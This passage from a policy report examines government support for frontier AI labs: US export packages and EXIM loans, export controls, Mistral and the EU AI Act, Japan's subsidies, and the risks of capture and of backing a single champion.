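- Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model. If anyone can download the model, it is enough for such a company to adapt and support it.
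- No member or subcontractor may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

The U.S. Department of Commerce can also reject a group on security grounds. Its *FAQs* give the example of a member whose staff are under criminal investigation over export controls.

This is a weak form of choosing champions. The rules don't limit the number of packages, and officials don't rank the proposals. They approve any package they judge to be in the national interest. Members remain subject to antitrust law. A French computer maker in the 1970s could count on orders that its rivals couldn't bid for, whereas an American AI company shares its sponsor with dozens of competitors. The programme does favour American companies as a group over Chinese ones, and companies that can organise a full package over those that can't. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply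 for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the government could end up approving deals that industry would have pursued anyway. The program's rules partly address this by favoring proposals where American officials could sway a buyer who is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But the department can approve a package for any market, and applicants don't need to name a buyer.

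The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reports that companies in all industries won $383 billion in deals with official help after January 2025, compared with $73.4 billion over the equivalent period under President Biden. These figures are of limited use because they count a sale that was already certain the same way as a contract that official help won from a Chinese competitor.

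### Export loans

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal lender that finances foreign purchases of American goods, would provide most of the programme's money. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that EXIM can have up to $135 billion in loans outstanding and had used about $34.1 billion of that. Congress was considering raising the limit to $205 billion. EXIM can lend the unused $100 billion for exports of any kind, although it is sometimes presented as money for AI. The bank had not announced how much it would lend for AI or at what interest rate.

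The interest rate determines the size of the subsidy, as it did with launch aid. Suppose a foreign company borrows $1 billion from EXIM to buy American servers and repays it in ten equal yearly instalments. EXIM charges 5%, while a commercial bank would charge 7%. The company pays EXIM about $130 million a year. Discounted at 7%, those payments are worth about $910 million today, so the loan contains a subsidy of roughly $90 million.

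How the buyer and the American supplier split that benefit depends on how much the supplier can raise its price. Unlike Airbus with launch aid, the supplier has nothing to repay. It gets its money when it delivers the servers, and EXIM bears the loss if the buyer defaults.

### Export controls

Licences matter a great deal for AI because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which aims to stop Chinese companies from training AI models in data centres outside China. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on.

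Companies headquartered in the United States don't need that licence for their own data centres in those five countries, as long as they report to the government. The bureau's reason is security, and it may well be a good one, but the rule also lets an American cloud company equip a data centre in Malaysia, for example, more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. It also makes the programme's faster licence reviews more valuable, because more sales to local buyers now need a licence.

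The government can open markets in the same way. That month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar. Like MITI's allotments of foreign currency, this help doesn't appear in any budget.

### Orders and favourable rules at home

The federal government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. With four suppliers, the Pentagon was more like a Japanese ministry choosing among six computer makers than a French ministry with only one.

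Other measures help the whole industry. A July 2025 order sped up federal permits for large data centres. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, after companies complained about having to follow different rules in different states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this was only an attempt to lighten regulation.

The Trump administration refused to promise to rescue failing AI companies. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, then said that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

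### Proposals for public shareholdings

In June 2026 Trump spoke in favour of giving the public a share in AI companies. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, has proposed that the public hold 50%.

These proposals differ from the earlier shareholdings because the state may not be paying for the shares. When France bought shares in Bull, the company got money it badly needed. If OpenAI gives shares away, it gets no new capital, and its existing shareholders bear the cost. Financially, that is closer to a tax than a subsidy, although the company may hope for goodwill in return. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so 5% would have been worth about $43 billion and 50% about $426 billion.

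Control depends on voting rights as well as the size of the holding. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A 5% holding in OpenAI on similar terms would give the public a share of any profits but little say in how the company behaves. Sanders's 50% could bring control only if the shares carried ordinary voting rights.

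The exports programme could also lead to government shareholdings in AI companies. Applicants have to list the federal support they would find most useful, and the examples in the call for proposals include equity investments, loans and guarantees. The government may not agree to these requests.

### Actions against the same companies

The government has also acted against companies it supports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of national security concerns. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

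The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission wanted to know about the safety incidents and the companies' safeguards and privacy policies. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The harshest measure arose from a dispute over how the military could use AI. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

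These cases shouldn't all count as the same kind of evidence. An export review of a model with unusual hacking ability, or an inquiry into safety incidents, is what one would hope to see from a government that hasn't been captured. The Pentagon dispute looks more like political direction, because the government used its power as a customer, and then went well beyond it, to change a company's policy. (A customer may of course refuse to buy on terms it dislikes. The supply-chain label was different because it could also cost Anthropic business with other military contractors.)

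### Mistral and the European AI Act

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the closest thing Europe has to a champion in frontier AI. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has been a shareholder since the company's first funding round. In February 2025, President Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In December 2025, the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement that gives its staff and agencies access to Mistral's models.

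Most of Mistral's money has been private. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%. In March 2026 a group of commercial banks and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, lent Mistral $830 million for a data centre near Paris. These investors and lenders can refuse to provide more money, so Mistral's position is much healthier than Bull's position in 1993, when almost all of that company's new capital came from the state.

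The European Union supports AI companies mainly through computing power. It lets them apply for time on public supercomputers, and it has set aside €20 billion through its InvestAI programme for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. France has backed AION, a bid worth about $10 billion. Several companies could use such a centre, so this is closer to shared research infrastructure than to support for one champion.

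France also tried to help by changing the law. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to include binding rules for the general models behind chatbots. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models instead, with no penalties at first. Germany had its own champion to consider, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned publicly against strict rules.

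The three governments lost on their main demand. The final law imposes binding duties on developers of general models, with fines for violations of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Every developer must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

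But several details suited Mistral. Developers that publish their models openly don't have to meet some of the documentation duties, unless the model is among the most powerful. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Above all, the law presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category only if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate is

$$\text{training calculations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

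where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters. Even if it had learned from 8 trillion tokens, a generous guess, its training would have taken about $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ calculations, roughly a thirtieth of the limit. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024 with 123 billion parameters, would have reached the limit with about 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained its largest model of that month on about 15 trillion, so the limit gave Mistral some time but no lasting exemption.

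The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Mistral signed the code of practice in 2025.

The evidence of capture is stronger here than in the case of Pan Am. France owned part of Mistral through Bpifrance, a former minister with shares in the company was lobbying, and the government took a position that helped the company. But Macron also argued openly that Europe shouldn't regulate an industry it didn't yet have, and he may simply have believed it. The campaign's appeal to European independence looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had made concessions for a European company that was negotiating with an American giant.

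France probably got only part of what it wanted because the other governments and the Parliament also had to agree to the law. A national regulator might have found it harder to refuse France.

### Japan

Japan at first spread its money widely. In February 2024 METI launched GENIAC, a programme that pays part of the computing costs of companies and universities that train AI models. It supported 10 projects in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third. Recipients included the Tokyo companies Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. In April 2024 METI also awarded 72.5 billion yen in subsidies to five companies to build computing centres.

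Japan's next plan is much more concentrated. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that METI would provide about 1 trillion yen over five years for a new joint company to develop a large domestic model. Reports in April 2026 named SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony as the founders. The planned support is about 18 times what the Fifth Generation project cost, before adjusting for inflation. Like that project, the plan pools staff from companies that would otherwise compete, but this time Japan is trying to catch up using a method that already works.

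With this plan and Rapidus in chips, METI has moved some way back towards backing single national companies. But the government is not reserving its own work for them. The Digital Agency, which runs an AI system for civil servants, has worked with both Preferred Networks and OpenAI. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no fines on any developer, foreign or domestic.

### Evidence of capture in American AI policy

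Nobody has yet measured capture in AI the way Bertrand and colleagues measured political direction in France. The most detailed study is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The table lists the channels of influence they named most often.

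| Channel | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it, of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and argue for their positions | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money influences researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers find out | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
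| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage | 7 |

The numbers show how often the experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works. Lobbying is easy to see and so easy to mention, while the experts might not think of information that a company successfully hid. With only 17 interviewees, replacing two could shift a result by 12 percentage points. The experts were also describing attempts to influence policy, which amount to capture only if they succeed. Still, information management matches what happened at Fukushima and Wirecard.

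The interviews also predate most of the industry's election spending. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Stigler's theory works best when the companies in an industry want the same policy, and AI companies evidently disagree about regulation. They have less reason to disagree about export loans or cheaper electricity, so capture may be more likely in those areas than in safety rules.

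### Instruments in use

The next table applies the eight instruments from the start of the record to companies that develop AI models. "Absent" means that no substantial programme of that kind exists.

| Instrument | United States | France and the EU | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equity | Proposed, at 5% to 50% | Used: Bpifrance's shares in Mistral | Used for the chipmaker Rapidus |
| Loans | Available to foreign buyers through EXIM; guarantees at home refused | Used: Bpifrance's part in the data-centre loan | Absent |
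| Research grants | Absent for commercial models | Used: time on public supercomputers; gigafactories proposed | Used: GENIAC; 1 trillion yen planned for one company |
| Public orders | Used, with several suppliers | Used: French armed forces | Used, but open to foreign companies |
| Import protection | Absent, apart from some bans on Chinese AI on official devices | Absent | Absent |
| Arranged mergers | Absent | Absent | A joint company, which METI plans to fund |
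| Diplomatic selling | Used: 33 selected packages | Used: Macron's promotion of Mistral | Absent |
| Lenient regulation | Used: licence exemption for American companies; challenges to state laws ordered | Sought in 2023 and partly granted | Used: an AI law without fines |

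## Which outcomes would recur with frontier AI labs

No government yet treats a frontier AI lab the way France treated Bull, but a government could, for example, buy a large stake in one lab and reserve public contracts for it. Whether the old outcomes would then recur depends on whether the conditions that produced them also hold for AI labs.

### How closely AI resembles aircraft

Airbus is the strongest example in favor of national champions, but Seabright credited part of its success to the industry's high fixed costs, falling unit costs and fairly uniform products. A company entering such an industry mainly needs commitment, which a state can supply. Seabright classed most software and computer hardware as industries where firms come and go and need to be flexible.

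AI labs certainly have high fixed costs. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that the computing used to train frontier models grows 2.5-fold each year while the cost of each calculation falls by 25%. The cost of training then grows each year by a factor of

$$2.5 \times 0.75 \approx 1.9$$

If a shortage of memory chips limits the fall in cost to 10%, the factor is 2.25. After three years, training a frontier model would cost almost 7 times as much without the shortage and 11 times as much with it.

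Unit costs also fall with scale, because a lab spreads the cost of training over every answer it sells. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) argues that these economies of scale might make the industry a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve more cheaply than several. But a lab probably keeps less of the benefit than an aircraft maker. Airbus's workers got faster with each A300 they built, and Boeing couldn't copy that experience. In AI, much of the saving comes from better chips and published methods, which rivals get too. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using a model as capable as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Models that anyone can download cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability.

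AI products vary more than airliners. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while translation ran on much less capable ones.

The bigger difference from aircraft is how quickly rivals replace a model. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models. The ten most popular models at the end of 2025 had accounted for only 20% of use four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Suppose a model and an airliner each cost $6 billion to develop. If rivals overtake the model after six months, it has to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to recover that money, while an airliner that sells for 20 years needs $25 million a month. A ministry that takes a year to approve a grant for a model might approve it after customers have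 switched to another.

These figures probably overstate how unstable the industry is. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, yet the study names only Anthropic, Google and xAI as having led it during the year. About half of the firms in the study used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to one. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes three major suppliers to large companies in April 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and notes that many customers build their systems around one of them. So the labs may outlast their models. Some of the money spent on one model also helps produce the next, as Catherine Mann argued about the A300.

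Labs also resemble aircraft makers in having made a lot of progress by spending more on a well-defined problem, in their case by training similar models with more computing power. Patient funding helps with that, but it helps less when somebody finds a better method, which leaves a champion with the wrong engineers, equipment and contracts. On balance, AI looks more like computers than aircraft, but confidence in this judgment is only moderate because nobody knows how long the present leaders will last.

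### Commercial success

The champions that did well had patient backers and had to win customers who could buy elsewhere. *Lessons from Past Industrial Policies* (Alvarez, Gallezot and colleagues, 2025), a French Treasury study of eight countries from 1945 to 2000, breaks this down into four conditions. The table applies them to AI.

| Condition | Example from the study | American labs | Mistral and Japanese developers |
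| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A credible market | French defence and nuclear power, where the state was the buyer | Met by private customers | Partly met, mainly by public buyers |
| Strong competition, or strict targets with clear rules for ending aid | South Korean loans that depended on exports | Met by competition | Met abroad, less so if one company gets most of the aid |
| Rival technologies kept open until it is time to build at scale | French high-speed trains, chosen over a rival design | Met while several labs compete | Doubtful for a single joint company |
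| A strong research base | American universities and defence research agencies | Met | Largely met |

American labs meet all four conditions without being champions. They would very likely succeed commercially as champions too, but government support would explain little of that success. The counterfactual problem recurs here and is worse when a firm already leads. If the government named OpenAI its champion and OpenAI's sales then doubled, nobody could tell whether champion status had helped.

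Mistral and the Japanese developers are a closer match for the old champions because they are catching up. Catching up is easier in AI than in aircraft in one respect, since last year's capabilities quickly become cheap. But the cost of reaching the frontier nearly doubles each year in the scenario above, and a follower has fewer customers to cover it. The leaders may also pull away if their models start doing much of the research, a risk Airbus did not face with Boeing.

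The French Treasury study has useful advice for followers. It attributes the failure of France's computer plan partly to competing directly with IBM, and notes that Taiwan's TSMC succeeded by entering a part of the chip industry that was still new. France also did well in nuclear power by giving up a national design. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep its own gas-cooled reactor, but the state electricity company, EDF, preferred an American one already in use abroad, and the government agreed. For Mistral, the equivalent might be to build on another developer's open model when it is better than Mistral's own, and to sell what American labs find hard to offer, such as systems that a French ministry can run entirely on its own machines.

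*When does industrial policy fail and when can it succeed?*, which compares European cases over six decades, is less encouraging. It argues that a country needs enough capable firms to use the help and policy aims that fit its institutions, and that a government can make up for the lack of one but not both. France has excellent AI researchers but few large labs, so by this account a plan that relies entirely on Mistral would need to fit French institutions well. Japan has plenty of capable firms, but is more likely to struggle to get them to commit their best people to a joint company, as it did in the Fifth Generation project.

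A supported follower could probably survive on public contracts and specialised work, but it is unlikely to reach the frontier and stay there. Confidence in both judgments is only moderate, partly because the French Treasury's conditions are weaker evidence than they look. Alvarez and colleagues picked well-known cases whose outcomes they already knew, and they didn't count projects that met the conditions but still failed. They also counted a policy as a success if the product kept its market after the aid ended, even if taxpayers didn't get their money back.

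### Slow ending of failed projects

Governments kept bad projects going when they could always find more money and when stopping would upset voters or partners or hurt national pride. None of this applies yet to American labs. They drop their unsuccessful models, and private investors decide whether to fund new ones. The Trump administration has also refused to promise a rescue, arguing that other labs would replace one that failed.

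That refusal is believable as long as a failure stays small, which it might not. Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Anthropic doesn't owe all this at once, and its revenue is growing fast, so the figure doesn't mean it can't pay. But chipmakers, landlords and lenders are counting on the money, and they would have a reason to ask the government to step in if Anthropic got into trouble.

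Several labs could also get into trouble together. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* compares frontier models to luxury cars because they can be sold profitably, but only to the minority of customers who need them, while cheap open models do the routine work. If investors have funded data centres on the assumption that everyone would buy frontier models, the losses will hit the whole industry. The argument that another lab would take over is weakest in that case.

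Seabright thought most champions were too big to fail, or perhaps "too prestigious to fail". A lab with commitments on this scale may already be too big to fail, and calling it a champion adds the problem of prestige. A drawn-out failure is unlikely while private investors bear the losses, but very likely if a state becomes the main shareholder of a single lab. Confidence in the second prediction can be high because the theory and the history of Bull both support it.

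### Dependence on subsidy

Bull came to depend on the state because it kept spending more than its customers would pay, and someone kept covering the difference. Anthropic, by contrast, nearly covers its costs from revenue. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still much faster than most companies grow.

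Private investors don't always enforce strict budgets, though. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's chips and in its data centres. An investor that is also a supplier has a reason to keep putting money in even when the shares alone don't justify it. NEC had a similar reason to keep its stake in Bull. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a rich private lender can refinance a bad project just as a government can. American labs may therefore have softer budgets than their private funding suggests, although the money at risk isn't the taxpayer's.

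American labs are more likely to come to depend on the government for permissions than for cash. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists chips, power, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets among the things they need from it. Pan Am similarly depended on the government for its routes.

The American leaders are unlikely to become dependent on public money (moderate confidence), but a follower that tries to stay at the frontier is likely to. Japan plans to give one developer a trillion yen over five years. If training costs keep nearly doubling every year, training a frontier model will cost more than 20 times as much by the end of that period, and the developer will probably ask the ministry for more money.

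### Shelter from rivals

Champions fell behind when a government guaranteed them customers or kept competitors out. American labs currently have no such protection. Several compete for the same customers, and a lab that makes little effort to improve for half a year will lose some of them to the others.

Security rules are the most likely way for frontier labs to gain protection from competition. The Cairo Review expects the labs to end up in an industry like American defence, with private ownership, security clearances, secret projects and a government that has priority in a crisis. Baer cites the defence industry as a warning. Four large firms now dominate it, and he argues that the mergers reduced competition and innovation. A rule that only cleared labs may sell to the military could be sensible in itself, but clearing a new company takes time and money, so the first few labs cleared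 would gain some protection from later ones.

A ban on Chinese open models would also protect American labs. There may be good security reasons for such a ban in government offices, but extending it to private companies would remove some of the cheapest competitors from the market and probably raise prices.

Full shelter from competition is unlikely in the United States while so many large companies want the business. It would very probably do more damage in AI than it did in aircraft, because AI advances faster. The A320 is still selling almost four decades after it entered service, but a protected lab could fall a generation behind in the time it takes a government to renew a contract.

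### Weaker scrutiny

Oversight failed at Fukushima and Crédit Lyonnais when the body overseeing a company also promoted it and relied on it for information. Both conditions are partly present in AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the federal government, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes the labs' exports. In June 2026 an executive order rejected mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The government therefore depends heavily on what the labs choose to show it.

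The brief restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 is evidence in the other direction. According to The Cairo Review, officials acted after Amazon reportedly told them about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify a broad restriction. Whoever was right, the government had a source outside the lab and used it, which NISA and BaFin were slow to do. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and a source without such a stake would be better.

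Lax oversight could cost far more in AI than the subsidies do. Suppose a government stands to lose $10 billion if its champion fails. Suppose also that going easy on the lab raises the chance of an accident that costs the public $1 trillion from 1% to 2% a year. The extra expected harm is

$$0.01 \times \$1\,\text{trillion} = \$10\,\text{billion a year}$$

Each year of weak oversight then costs as much as losing the whole investment. If the worst accident would cost only $10 billion, the extra harm is $100 million a year and the investment matters more. Nobody has good estimates of either the chance or the cost of such an accident. But Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, so large harms to outsiders are plausible. A dangerous model could hurt people in countries that had no say in the policy, whereas the failed Concorde programme mostly hurt taxpayers.

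A state that owned a large share of a lab it regulated would very likely scrutinize it less, because this conflict of interest isn't specific to banks or power stations. Some weakening is plausible under current American arrangements, but the evidence is mixed.

### Political direction

Politicians direct a company when they want something from it and it needs something from them. In the French data, they wanted jobs in closely fought districts. An AI lab has fewer factories to keep open, though politicians may care where it builds data centres. They are more likely to want military access to its models, a say in when a model is released, or a chatbot that answers political questions their way.

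This has already begun, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The Cairo Review also reports that some AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and a conversation before each big release, whether or not the rules require them. Officials can use this expectation to promote safety, but they can also use it for anything else they want, because nobody has written down what it is for.

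Of the seven outcomes, political direction is the most likely to recur. It doesn't require government ownership, because officials can already use contracts and licences to influence the labs. Owning shares would also give the government votes.

### Subsidy contests between states

Countries got into subsidy contests when an industry had room for only a few firms and each government did better by paying, whatever the others did. Frontier AI has few leading firms, and governments certainly believe there is something to win. Stan reports that in October 2026 Chinese state media said Beijing had cleared two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, to take their models overseas. The American export packages are aimed at the same buyers. The wider trend points the same way. Alvarez and colleagues cite a count of new trade-related industrial policy measures worldwide, which rose from 381 in 2009 to 823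 in 2019. (It counts measures, so a small grant weighs as much as a large one.)

A subsidy contest between governments is likely (fairly high confidence), but its effects are harder to predict. Cheap open models may compete away the profits governments want to capture, in which case the subsidies would mostly benefit customers in other countries, as Krugman warned. That would waste the governments' money without being a disaster for the world. Whatever the effects, international rules offer little protection, because WTO subsidy rules cover goods such as chips and mostly don't apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

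Governments can also compete by regulating their own labs less strictly. A country that drops a safety test to get a model out sooner may gain some sales, while foreigners bear part of the risk. Aircraft makers faced less of this kind of competition because an airliner needs approval from the countries it flies to. AI models have no comparable system of approvals. A contest to loosen safety rules would be worse than the subsidy contest over Airbus, and governments could join it without spending anything.

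### One protected lab or open support

Most of these outcomes would depend on how a government designs its support. In one hypothetical design, a ministry buys 40% of one lab, reserves all public AI work for it, and decides whether its models are safe to release. In another, the government pays 30% of the computing costs of any lab that meets published conditions. The payments stop after four years, the government owns no shares, and a separate agency with its own budget and testers decides whether models are safe to release.

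| Outcome | One protected lab | Open support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial success | Depends on one lab having the right approach | Several approaches get a chance, with less money for each |
| Slow ending of failures | The ministry has to write off its own shares | A lab that can't raise its 70% gets nothing |
| Dependence on subsidy | The lab can expect another rescue | Aid ends on a known date, unless the labs get it extended |
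| Shelter from rivals | Public buyers can't go elsewhere | Labs compete for every customer |
| Weaker scrutiny | A strict decision lowers the value of the ministry's shares | The agency loses nothing by being strict, but still needs information from the labs |
| Political direction | Ministers have votes, contracts and approvals to use | Ministers find it harder to single out one lab |
| Subsidy contests | Other governments respond | Other governments respond |

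The second design works largely because the state pays only 30% of a project's cost. Private investors have to find $7 billion for a $10 billion project, and if they lose faith and stop paying, the state's funding stops too, without a minister having to announce a closure. A government could still undo this safeguard by guaranteeing the investors' money.

France tried something like both designs in electronics. According to Alvarez and colleagues, it supported a single chip company, Sescosem, for years without success, then spread its money over several companies, and new microelectronics firms emerged in the 1980s. The comparison is only suggestive, because the second policy came later and some of its engineers may have trained under the first.

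Open support has weaknesses too. In a country the size of France, dividing the money among five labs could leave all of them too small to matter. The next government could abandon the four-year limit, and the labs would have a strong incentive to lobby together for an extension. Open support also does nothing to prevent a subsidy contest, which only an agreement between governments can limit.

The American exports programme is closer to open support than to protecting a lab, but it has no separate overseer and no obvious point at which a company should stop needing its help.

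### The case for champion status

As The Cairo Review points out, a lab that withholds a model because it is too good at finding security flaws has already accepted that such a model is not an ordinary product. On security grounds, a government might reasonably want to be sure that it can use the model for defence, and that the company will protect it from theft and won't fail or fall into foreign hands. A close relationship with one or two labs would make all of that easier.

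Gabriela Rodriguez makes the broader case for state-backed firms in the American Compass study of Airbus. She argues that governments funded a challenger to Boeing because no private investor would, and that shareholders can be bad for a company that needs to invest for the long term. Boeing spent more than $30 billion buying back shares while it was developing the 737 MAX. A lab whose owners want quick returns might similarly cut work that brings returns late or never, such as safety research. Her first point applies to Mistral and Japan much better than to the United States, where private investors have been almost too willing to fund labs. Her second applies to any lab that sells shares to the public, though a government that wants jobs or a launch before an election can be impatient too.

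Another argument is that the public should share in the gains. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to American public funds, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Shares have an advantage over taxes on profits because they gain value long before a company reports a profit. A stake in every leading lab also gives the government less reason to favour one of them.

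But it does give the government a reason to regulate all of them lightly. Suppose the companies are worth $2 trillion together, so a 5% stake is worth $100 billion. A safety rule that lowers their value by a tenth then costs the public fund $10 billion, and finance ministry officials will point that out. OpenAI made its offer partly to ease political pressure over the risks of its models, according to *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan in June. If some labs give shares and others don't, officials could easily end up friendlier to those that did. A fund that can't vote its shares, run by people who have no part in regulation, would reduce the problem without removing it.

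The best argument for champion status is the leverage it could give the government over safety. No American law requires a lab to get approval before it releases a model, and a new law could take years. A government that supplies loans, power and export licences can attach conditions to them now. South Korea required companies to export to keep their cheap loans, and a government could similarly require labs to pass outside tests and report accidents. This works only if officials are prepared to withdraw the help from a lab, which they are much more likely to do if they have five labs than if they have only one.

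### The case against champion status

Baer argues that protection leaves companies unable to compete when it ends, as happened to Pan Am and TWA. He accepts industrial policy as long as governments don't loosen competition law, and he praises the American subsidies for chips and clean energy that began in 2022 for meeting that condition. His examples are mostly companies that failed, so they can't show how often protection has this effect. But they fit the evidence from Japan, where the industries that did best abroad usually had strong competition at home.

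Seabright objects that governments are slow to close failures. He joked that if champions had dominated the computer industry in the 1970s, we would all still be using mainframes. Nobody can test that claim, but Bull's history gives it some support. His objection is especially strong for AI, where the most popular product changes every few months.

Korinek and Vipra are concerned that if AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy, a company that dominates it could accumulate more power than any company has had before. The older debate about national champions never had to consider this. A state that picks one lab, shields it and owns part of it would speed up that concentration of power and share in it. The worst result could be a government and a company that nobody else can check, whereas in the older cases the worst result of close ties between a ministry and a firm was usually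 an expensive product or a careless regulator.

For the United States, the case against backing a national champion is clearly stronger than the case for it. Its labs already have customers and capital, and the government can get secure access, a share of the profits and safety conditions without favouring one lab. France and Japan have a better argument for spending public money, since private investors may not fund a domestic lab on their own. But that argument doesn't justify letting the ministry that funds the lab also judge whether it is safe.

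All of this assumes that there will be several labs to choose from. If training costs keep nearly doubling and the industry becomes the natural monopoly that Korinek and Vipra think possible, one lab might win without government support. The government would then be dealing with a company closer to AT&T than to Airbus, and there would be no other labs for open support to help. A separate regulator would matter even more in that case, because customers could no longer punish the lab by switching to a competitor.
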